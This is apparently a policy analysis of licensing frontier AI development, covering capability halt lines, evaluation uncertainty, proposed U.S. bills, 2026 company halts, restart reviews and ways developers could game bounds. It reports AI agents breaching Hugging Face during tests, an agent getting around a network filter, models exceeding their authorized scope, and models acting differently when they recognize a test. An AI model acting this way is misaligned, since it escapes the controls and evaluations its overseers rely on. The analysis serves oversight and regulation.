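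AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A test where results jump like this works as a danger line but gives no warning, so the halt line would have to use an easier test. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. OpenAI was evaluating GPT-6 Astra internally by early August. If completing The Last Ones had been the halt line and Zero Energy the danger line, regulators would have had about four months' warning across the industry, though possibly less for any one developer.

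Even a clear result on such a test can mislead. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which Zero Energy was easier than a real attack. No human defenders responded, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test may also have understated the models' abilities, since better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved their results. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Evaluators can't easily turn these effects into an error factor, so the margin for dangers of this kind has to rest partly on judgment.

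### Sudden jumps and failed forecasts

The halt-line formula assumes that capability grows smoothly. In the example, the danger line is four times the halt line. If a model's measured time horizon of eight hours is accurate, it could quadruple before the next test without passing the danger line. But if the test understated the time horizon by a factor of 3.4, the true figure is already 27 hours, and a jump of 20% would pass the danger line.

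Jumps of that size do happen. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. With a doubling time of 89 days, it would have been 1.6 times as high. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact, since the newer measurement was very uncertain. A regulator who saw a sudden rise would often have to decide whether to call a halt without knowing if the rise came from the model or the measurement.

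AISI has repeatedly had to revise its estimate of how quickly cyber capability is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured at an 80% success rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. A jump can also occur without a new release. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a response titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

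If a developer could predict a model's capabilities before training it, the regulator could widen the margin when a large jump was likely. Some evidence suggests that short-range prediction is possible. METR had judged that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves and escaping control. The later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on trend and low-risk in these respects. METR's judgment gave OpenAI some room for further development without a full reassessment, much as an envelope license would, although METR had no power to stop the company.

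Longer-range forecasts have been less accurate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that forecasts made a month earlier already looked much too conservative. The best measured model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours, and the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By November, models had reportedly reached about a working week.

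Training compute is also not a dependable guide, as GPT-5 showed. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl attribute the rise in the best overall score on FrontierMath, from about 10% to 25% during 2025, largely to better development techniques rather than larger training runs.

Public models can also give a misleading picture of the trend. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including test scores for three unreleased models stronger than any public model. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, argues that someone looking only at public models could have believed the pace had hardly changed, apart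 from one step at Mythos. Anthropic redacted much of METR's reasoning, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Still, a regulator should calculate the doubling time from all of a developer's models, including those it never releases.

Frequent testing is most valuable when the regulator has the trend wrong. If the doubling time fell from 89 to 45 days, the right halt line in the example would fall from 8.0 to 6.8 hours with tests every two weeks, and from 4.4 to 2.1 hours with tests every three months. A regulator that missed the change would have a halt line 17% too high if it tested every two weeks, and more than twice as high as it should be if it tested every three months.

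Testing only at calendar intervals may still miss a jump in capability from one training run or one new tool, so the specimen license adds tests tied to those events. If a model scores well above the developer's forecast, a license could also require the developer to retest it before using it internally, even when the score is below the halt line.

### Stopping on proof or on doubt

A license must also specify how sure evaluators need to be that a model has reached the danger line before work stops. It could require a halt only once they have shown that the model has reached the line or, more strictly, as soon as they cannot rule that out.

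With METR's interval for Mythos Preview, the two rules call for a halt at very different estimates. Leaving growth aside, evaluators could no longer rule out a 32-hour time horizon once their estimate reached about nine hours, because the upper end of the interval would then be 32 hours. They could show that the model had passed 32 hours only when the estimate reached about 60 hours, which would put the lower end at 32. At an 89-day doubling time, the time horizon takes eight months to grow from nine hours to 60. Evaluators could not reliably have measured 60 hours with the suite METR had when it tested Mythos Preview, so the rule that requires proof might never have led to a halt.

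OpenAI applied the stricter rule to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Under its safety framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reports that after several days of evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

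The evidence took longer to gather. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, still described it as preliminary. OpenAI did not conclude that the model met the threshold until September 1, 25 days after the first announcement.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on it. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

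If capability doubles every 89 days, it grows by a factor of about 1.2 in 25 days, which is the example's whole allowance for growth. A developer that kept working at full speed until it had proof would have used up that allowance. The early warning was correct in this case, by OpenAI's own assessment, but one case isn't enough to tell how often such warnings would be false.

The stricter rule might have produced a false alarm for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the danger line had been set at 32 hours to prevent fully automated AI research, the rule would have required a halt under all three of METR's ways of scoring cheating, because even the lowest estimate had an upper end of 40 hours. Yet after looking at other evidence, METR did not believe the model could fully automate AI research.

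### False alarms and missed crossings

The choice between the rules depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed crossing. Let p be the probability that a model has passed the danger line, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a missed crossing. Halting is the better choice when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a missed crossing does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should halt once p exceeds 5%.

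The choice between these rules depends on how bad a missed crossing is compared with a false alarm. If evaluators read a 95% interval as a probability statement, there is a 2.5% chance that the true value lies above the upper end. Stopping as soon as the upper end reaches the danger line then makes sense if a missed crossing is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. Waiting until the lower end reaches it makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a missed crossing. Few regulators would defend the second ratio for a model that could attack hospitals or power grids.

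False alarms still do harm beyond their cost to the developer. People who could have used the model to fix security flaws have to wait, and repeated false alarms would strengthen the case for a looser bound. Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If a safe model had a 2.5% chance of a falsely high score at each test, and the errors were independent, a year of tests every two weeks would have a 48% chance of producing at least one false alarm. An immediate retest would catch many of these, but it would repeat any error that comes from the tasks themselves.

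A missed crossing becomes more harmful with time, because the developer continues its work until a later test detects the crossing. Meanwhile, staff may give the model access to more of the company's systems or use it to build a stronger successor, and a thief who copies the model can keep using it after the developer stops.

Developers also gain from poor tests if work stops only on proof that a model has crossed the limit, because uncertainty lets them continue, but they gain from accurate tests if work stops when there is doubt. In the example, halving the error factor would raise the halt line from 8 to 16 hours. That would give the developer another 89 days of work at the assumed doubling time, and so a good reason to pay for harder tasks and more human comparisons.

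But no test can rule out anything completely, so the stricter rule needs a stated level of confidence. Without one, the decision to halt a model could depend largely on how cautious the evaluator is. OpenAI gave no probability in its August statement, so outsiders could not tell whether it thought a crossing was likely or only possible.

A license could make false alarms less disruptive by using both rules. Koessler and colleagues note that many industries have two risk thresholds, one above which a risk is unacceptable and a lower one above which a company must reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. An envelope license could require a pause when tests leave it unclear whether a model has crossed the halt line. The developer would stop further training and any expansion of internal use for a fixed period, say 30 days, while evaluators ran stronger tests. If they ruled out a crossing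 at the stated level of confidence, work would resume without a full restart review. If they confirmed a crossing or remained unsure, the full halt would follow. Capability must not grow during the pause, because the halt line leaves no margin for a second delay.

This works only if evaluators have a stronger test ready. OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra in 25 days partly because it could build a new test from recent flaws. If evaluators had to start building a test like Zero Energy after the alarm, the developer might wait five months for an answer, and the next model could make that test obsolete too.

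## What a halt stops, who can order it and how work resumes

A license has to name the activities that must stop when a test result reaches the halt line, because the developer can carry on with any it leaves out. At that point the developer is training the model further, letting staff use it, running agents on it and working on successors, and it may also be selling access to customers.

### What a halt can cover

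| If a halt stops only | The developer can still | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the model | Use the existing version and give it better tools | The model helps to build a stronger successor |
| Use of the model by staff | Train it further | Its abilities keep growing, and a thief could copy a stronger version |
| Agents already running | Let staff use the model directly and start new agents later | The same work resumes under closer human direction |
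| Work on successor models | Use, improve and sell the current model | The model that set off the halt stays in use |
| Release to customers | Train and use the model in-house | Nearly all internal iteration continues |

The specimen license requires the developer to stop training and using the models involved within 24 hours. That covers every row of the table except successors. This gap is serious because the halt also frees up chips. If the halted model and a successor each used half of a company's computing power, the company could double the successor's share the next day. The successor would face the same tests, but it might train for weeks before reaching the halt line. A license could close this gap by also stopping any training run that the developer forecasts will reach the line.

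The developer could also train another model on the halted model's answers. This technique, called distillation, transfers some of the halted model's abilities without copying the model itself, so a halt needs to cover models trained this way as well as modified copies.

A sudden stop can cause harm when outsiders depend on the model. A hospital or power company may need time to switch to an older version. There is less reason to delay when only the developer's staff use the model, although agents stopped halfway through changing a company's software may leave it broken. The license could allow a short, supervised shutdown for such work and require everything else to stop at once.

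### Safety research on a halted model

Evaluators have to run a model to find out whether a halt was a false alarm, and researchers have to experiment on it to see whether a repair works. If a halt barred all work with the model, the developer would have little new evidence to bring to the restart review. But safety research can also add to a model's capabilities. For instance, a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better agent.

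Tests can be dangerous. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. A halt that exempted all testing would not have stopped that evaluation.

A license could set conditions for research during a halt instead of exempting everything that counts as safety work. The developer would submit a list of experiments, run them on machines with no outside connection and send the results to the regulator. A limit on computing power would not be enough by itself, because post-training can meaningfully improve a model with little compute. The license would also have to forbid the developer from using any modified version outside the approved experiments.

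### Automatic and ordered halts

The specimen license uses an automatic halt, which ends the developer's permission when the test result comes in. Under an ordered halt, the permission would continue until an official or a court decided otherwise.

The choice affects how high the halt line can be set, because time spent deciding adds to the delay before work stops. In the earlier example with a 32-hour danger line, a seven-day delay put the halt line at 8.0 hours. If officials needed 30 days to gather evidence and issue an order, the line would have to fall to 6.7 hours. If the halt were automatic and took one day, the line could rise to 8.4 hours.

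An automatic halt also spares officials from declaring a danger while a company and its customers complain. The developer can still dispute the test, but only after stopping. But the rule can't take circumstances into account. Work must stop even if the alarm is false, or if the model that crossed the bound is helping to repair a serious security flaw at the time. An automatic halt also works only for dangers that the license names, so the regulator would still need the power to order a halt if a model developed a harmful ability that nobody had thought to test for.

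In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act already sets a procedure for suspending, withdrawing or revoking a license (5 U.S.C. 558(c)). Before opening proceedings, the agency must normally give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify the action and an opportunity to show or achieve compliance. The agency can skip these steps if the holder acted willfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

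A halt over a dangerous capability would probably fit the safety exception, but the agency might have to defend that judgment in court. If the exception did not apply, it is unclear what achieving compliance would mean. A company can repair a faulty safeguard in weeks, but shelving the model may be the only way to get back under a capability bound.

An automatic halt might avoid the procedure. If the license never authorized work past the halt line, the agency withdraws no permission when a model reaches it. A developer could reply that losing the use of a model it built lawfully amounts to a suspension. No court has ruled on such a license for frontier AI, so the statute creating it should state explicitly that permission ends at the line.

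Under the same subsection, if the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal properly and on time, the old license stays in force until the agency decides. A developer that had done so could therefore keep working past the specimen license's 12-month limit, within the old bounds. Congress could make an exception for AI licenses, but it would have to do so expressly.

### The FRONTIER Act

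The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill whose lead sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, relies on ordered halts and does not license development. Large developers would have to register each year before developing or operating a frontier model, but the bill sets no capability level at which registration would lapse.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Larger developers have more duties, and each tier of developer also has the duties of the tiers below it.

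| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
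| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. The independent verification organization (IVO) judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs and could revoke an IVO's license, for example if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

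An IVO would have access to the company's records, systems and staff, and would report at least every six months. If new capabilities or changes to a model invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have to file a further report within seven days. The developer and the IVO would then have three weeks to agree on a response for the Under Secretary. If capability doubled every 89 days, it could grow by a factor of 1.24 over those 28 days.

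An IVO can't itself stop work. If it determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

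The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. This power applies to developers in all three tiers and doesn't depend on a referral. The process has two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule on the request within 30 days of receiving it.
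2. The Secretary issues a final order, with written findings, while the provisional one is still in force. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

If the developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order would remain in force unless the court decided otherwise.

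An order could apply only to particular users or purposes, so the Secretary could allow safety research to continue. By default, it would also cover modified copies of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs (distillation). It would not cover a successor that the company trained separately by the same methods unless the Secretary named that model too.

A developer that defied an order would face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and individuals who willfully did so could go to prison for up to ten years. Breaching the reporting and verification duties would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

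### Gaps in the bill's coverage

The definitions of "substantial modification" and deployment could leave gaps. A substantial modification is a significant change in "how such model is deployed", such as releasing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or adding a feature, and deployment means making the model available to outsiders. A company that trained a model further but used it only in-house would therefore not have substantially modified it, however much its capabilities grew. The quarterly reports and the IVO's duty to respond to new capabilities partly make up for this, but only for the larger developers.

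The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold by regulation but never lower it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but calls this a weakness, because better methods could let a developer reach the same capabilities with less compute. The example of GPT-5 supports his point. King wants officials to be able to lower the threshold too, and suggests that the law should also cover models that score high on designated tests. He also objects that the top tier requires both high revenue and high spending. A company could spend well over $10 billion on research before selling anything and still avoid IVO review.

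King's main argument for the bill is that it fixes few technical standards in law. Verification organizations would update their methods as models changed and compete on speed and competence. But developers would choose their own verifier, and some might prefer a lenient one. The bill addresses this problem mainly through licensing.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had judged the sponsors' earlier draft harmful on balance, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases.

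Much of the criticism concerns the bill's proposed ban on states adding their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, warns that if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the ban on state rules could remain in force.

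LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on July 23. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a December floor vote was possible, Saxena reported. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws with stronger public protections than the federal law. A week later, she had not released the new text.

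### A judge or a kill switch

Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would let the government block a model in similar circumstances, but only through a court. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's account of the bill. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The harm would have to be the same size as in the FRONTIER Act and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

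The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The table compares the three proposals.

| | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of similar harm from three listed causes | An incident outside structured testing |
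| Main target | Development, deployment and internal use | A model's release or use | Systems on offer to outside customers |

The main argument for requiring a judge is that officials can misuse the power to stop a company. The government used this kind of power in June, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the government's actions that month as a de facto licensing scheme and calls for a clearly defined procedure instead.

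Going to court first also takes time, and a judge would have to weigh technical evidence on which experts may disagree. At an 89-day doubling time, capability grows by about 6% during each week of argument. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act first and defend a final order in court later. Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic also has an interest in how hard it is to halt a model, so lawmakers have reason to compare its proposal with stricter ones. The proposal was still a draft that the company was showing to lawmakers when Politico reported on it on October 16.

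The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also a House bill, would make companies keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and brought in at least $500 million in the previous year. The Secretary could act after an incident such as a model resisting a shutdown, concealing its actions from monitors or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths.

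A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. While it appealed, it would have to obey the order and preserve the model's weights and records, which investigators might need. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

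Representative Ted Lieu, the Democrat who leads the effort, argues that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, so the government needs clear authority to shut down one that goes out of control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that such a law was very unlikely to let officials stop a cyber intrusion immediately. He expects the power to cause unforeseen problems and thinks companies might do only the minimum the law requires.

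The bill would do little about internal development in any case. Broadband Breakfast points out that it doesn't cover structured tests or systems that outsiders can't use, so it might not apply to an incident like the Hugging Face breach. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill, H.R. 9917, before the current session ends in January 2027, but in late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

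### The halts of 2026

Several halts took place in 2026 without any of these laws. Apart from the government's action in June, the companies decided for themselves when to stop and resume. Besides the August restrictions on internal work with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the following halts.

| Halt | What came before it | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face and concern about Astra's cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for the latest models | Two weeks |
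| OpenAI, August | The same events | The largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic, August | Breaches of outside organizations during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Agents getting past network restrictions | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI was confident in added safeguards |
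| OpenAI, September | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authorized scope | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

OpenAI announced a two-week pause on August 18, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered only reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI restarted the larger run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

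Anthropic paused its riskier training environments but not all training. It described the pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, a month after the company disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI's September halt was much broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got around a network filter on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents probing government websites during the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI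 later published a system card for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so work on the series continued.

These cases show that a large developer can stop major training work for weeks and then resume it. If capability doubles with every four months of development, a two-week halt after each doubling would take up about 10% of a developer's time, compared with 43% for a three-month restart review. But the companies chose halts they could tolerate, and no law required them to convince an outsider before resuming. A regulator would probably need longer, at least until it had evaluators on site.

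Most of these halts followed something a model had done, rather than a test score crossing a fixed level, so a license with bounds only on capability might not have required them. The specimen license requires a developer to stop using a model when a safeguard fails, but that clause doesn't mention training, and the September incident happened during a training run. The clause should cover both use and training.

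The FRONTIER Act might not have required the September halt either. An agent contacting an outside chatbot is a clear sign that a safeguard failed, but it would be hard to show from that alone that more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage was imminent. OpenAI stopped on weaker evidence than the bill would require of the government.

A halt also depends on someone noticing the problem. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. The specimen license requires the ability to shut down every agent within an hour, but that ability would not have helped before then.

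### What a restart review has to decide

The evidence needed to resume work depends on why it stopped. After a suspected false alarm, evaluators need a stronger test that rules out, at the license's stated level of confidence, that the model crossed a capability bound. After a safeguard fails, the developer must find the cause, repair the safeguard and let someone else try to get around it. After a real crossing, better tests won't help, so the developer must show that its safeguards are strong enough for the current model.

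A safety case is one way to organize that evidence into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Suppose the developer in the specimen license has a model with a time horizon of 14 hours and wants staff to use it again. Its safety case might claim that thieves can't copy the model, that monitors would catch an agent acting without permission, and that staff could shut down every agent in time. Each claim would need its own evidence, such as the results of a simulated theft. Reviewers would then look for the weakest claim, because the whole argument can fail if one necessary claim does.

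A safety case for further training is harder to make because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to forecast the model's abilities and show that its safeguards would still work if the forecast was too low. If it expected a 20-hour time horizon and its forecasts had sometimes been wrong by a factor of two, it would need safeguards adequate for a model with a 40-hour horizon. It would also have to name the checkpoint results at which it would stop. Approval would cover training only up to those results, so the regulator would in effect be granting a new envelope.

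The developer is best placed to write the safety case because it knows its systems, but it shouldn't evaluate its own case. Independent evaluators can look for flaws and repeat the key tests, while the regulator decides how much risk is acceptable.

The rules must also settle whether a halt continues when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the FRONTIER Act, a halt ends unless the Secretary makes a new finding every 90 days. Under the specimen license, a halt continues until the regulator approves a restart. In the earlier example, a halt was justified whenever the probability of danger exceeded 5%, so work should stay halted if a review puts that probability at 20%. But a regulator required to show that danger was more likely than not would have to let work resume.

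Requiring the developer to prove safety also has a drawback: a slow or overcautious regulator can prolong a halt by doing nothing. The specimen license sets a 60-day deadline but keeps the halt in force if the regulator misses it. If work resumed automatically, a developer could gain by submitting long documents just before the deadline. One compromise would be to let approved safety research expand after a missed deadline and let the developer ask a court for a decision. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary 14 days to answer a request to lift an order, but a full review of a new safety case could easily take longer.

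If the regulator approves a restart, it usually has to set new bounds. In the specimen license, a halt at 12 hours leaves 0.4 doublings before the 16-hour danger line, or about 50 days of growth at a four-month doubling time. If the halt line stayed at 12 hours, work would stop again at the next test. The regulator can raise both lines in return for stronger safeguards, or leave them in place and permit only limited use of the existing model. Raising them just because the developer has reached them would cause the upward drift that makes bounds too loose.

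Work can also resume in stages. Staff might first use the model without tools, then run a few closely monitored agents. Further training would wait until the safeguards had worked under those conditions, because researchers who have built a stronger model will still know how to build it if work is halted again, whereas a developer can withdraw a tool in minutes. At each stage the regulator could require a minimum period of use and a new attempt to defeat the safeguards. Running ten agents without incident would still be weak evidence that a thousand would be safe, so the number should rise in steps small enough for monitors to keep up.

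## How a developer can stay within the bounds on paper

A staged restart, like the rest of the license, depends on test results and reports that the developer helps produce. A developer that wants to keep working wants those results to fall just below the level that triggers a halt, and it can often achieve this without falsifying anything. No AI company has yet worked under such a license, so the evidence on how licensees behave comes from other industries.

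### Dividing the work

The specimen license forbids any training run that uses more than ten times Model A's compute. Suppose the developer trains Model B with eight times Model A's compute and stops. It then starts a new run from Model B's weights and uses the same amount again. Neither run breaks the limit, but the final model took 16 times Model A's compute in total.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, closes this gap by counting later fine-tuning toward its computing threshold. A license could likewise limit the total compute used to develop a model. But the developer could still train two models side by side, each with eight times Model A's compute, and use one's answers to train the other. The bill's threshold doesn't clearly include the compute used to train the model that supplied the answers.

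A developer can also divide work among legal entities. The FRONTIER Act adds up the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates, but it defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition might leave out a subsidiary the developer owns directly. A court could well reject that reading, but the specimen license avoids the argument by covering all companies under common control.

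Small changes can also add up. Kwon and Casper found that existing rules mostly let developers decide which changes to a model are material. If a license required a new test only after a change that raised capability by at least 10%, ten changes of 9% each would raise capability to about 2.4 times its original level without a test. The specimen license limits this problem by requiring tests every four weeks, however small the changes.

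### Gains that the measure leaves out

After training, a developer can still improve a model by letting it reason longer about each question or by giving it better software to work with. A limit on training compute does not restrict these gains. A capability bound covers them only if evaluators test the model with the same reasoning time and software that staff use.

For example, suppose evaluators calculate the time horizon from single attempts, and the model completes a certain 20-hour task one time in five. The task is beyond the model's 50% time horizon. But if staff run the model ten times and a program picks out a successful attempt, they get a correct result 89% of the time. Four attempts are enough to give them more than a 50% chance. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the program can recognize success, which is often realistic for software but much less so for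 open research questions.

Kwon and Casper describe internal systems in which employees rewrite a model's standing instructions, or one AI system decides which others to call. Such combinations can behave in ways that no single system does. The specimen license requires evaluators to test combinations of models with the best available tools, and to repeat the tests before any model gains a new type of tool. A developer could finish a much better version of an existing tool the week after a test and still comply without repeating it.

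A license could reduce this gap by requiring evaluators to use as much computing power on each task as the developer's heaviest internal users do. That would make tests slower and more expensive, and the developer would have to disclose how its staff work.

### Weak tests

A test result also depends on elicitation, which is how hard evaluators try to bring out a model's full ability. Suppose a careless test gives a model half the time horizon that a thorough one would. Under the specimen license, the model's true time horizon would be 24 hours by the time it scored 12 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the developer would gain four months of work and pass the 16-hour danger line during that time.

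It would be hard to prove that the developer did this on purpose, because a small budget, a short deadline or a basic set of tools can each have an innocent explanation. The regulator may not even learn of these limits. Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York require summaries of a company's risk assessments for internal use, but not the evaluation data behind them.

Models themselves may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

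### Volkswagen's emissions software

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen equipped certain diesel vehicles with software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

The EPA said Volkswagen had admitted to equipping nearly half a million vehicles with software that cheated emissions tests (Yacobucci, 2015). The agency's first notice of violation, on September 18, 2015, alleged that the software was in four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, so the official test had missed it in seven model years in a row.

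DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* traces the discovery of Volkswagen's software to a 2014 analysis by a West Virginia University team and the International Council on Clean Transportation, which cast doubt on the cars' emissions in actual use. Regulators then uncovered the software. A week after notifying Volkswagen, the EPA told all vehicle manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for such devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

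Cheating on an AI license would be harder to detect than cheating on a car emissions test if only the developer's staff used the model. Anyone can buy or borrow a car and measure its exhaust on the road, but outsiders couldn't test such a model. If the developer ran it with stronger tools or fewer restrictions than it had during its test, only an insider or an inspector could find out.

### Choosing a lenient evaluator

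The specimen license requires regulator-approved evaluators but doesn't specify who picks one from the approved list. If the developer picks, it can get a favorable result even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is slightly above the halt line, and each of five evaluators has a 30% chance of scoring it below the line because tests are inexact. If their errors are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one would clear the model. A developer with some idea of how each evaluator works would know which to hire.

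Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own auditors and verification organizations. Neither the developer nor its auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not tie payment to the audit's result. The Under Secretary would write separate conflict-of-interest rules for verification organizations. These provisions would prevent a developer from buying good results directly, but an auditor would still know that the developer could hire someone else next year.

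Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach and campaigns for it, argues that competition would lead verification organizations to improve their methods and that the government could revoke an organization's license if its work proved unreliable. The bill would require revocation in some cases, such as when models that an organization had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The organization could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

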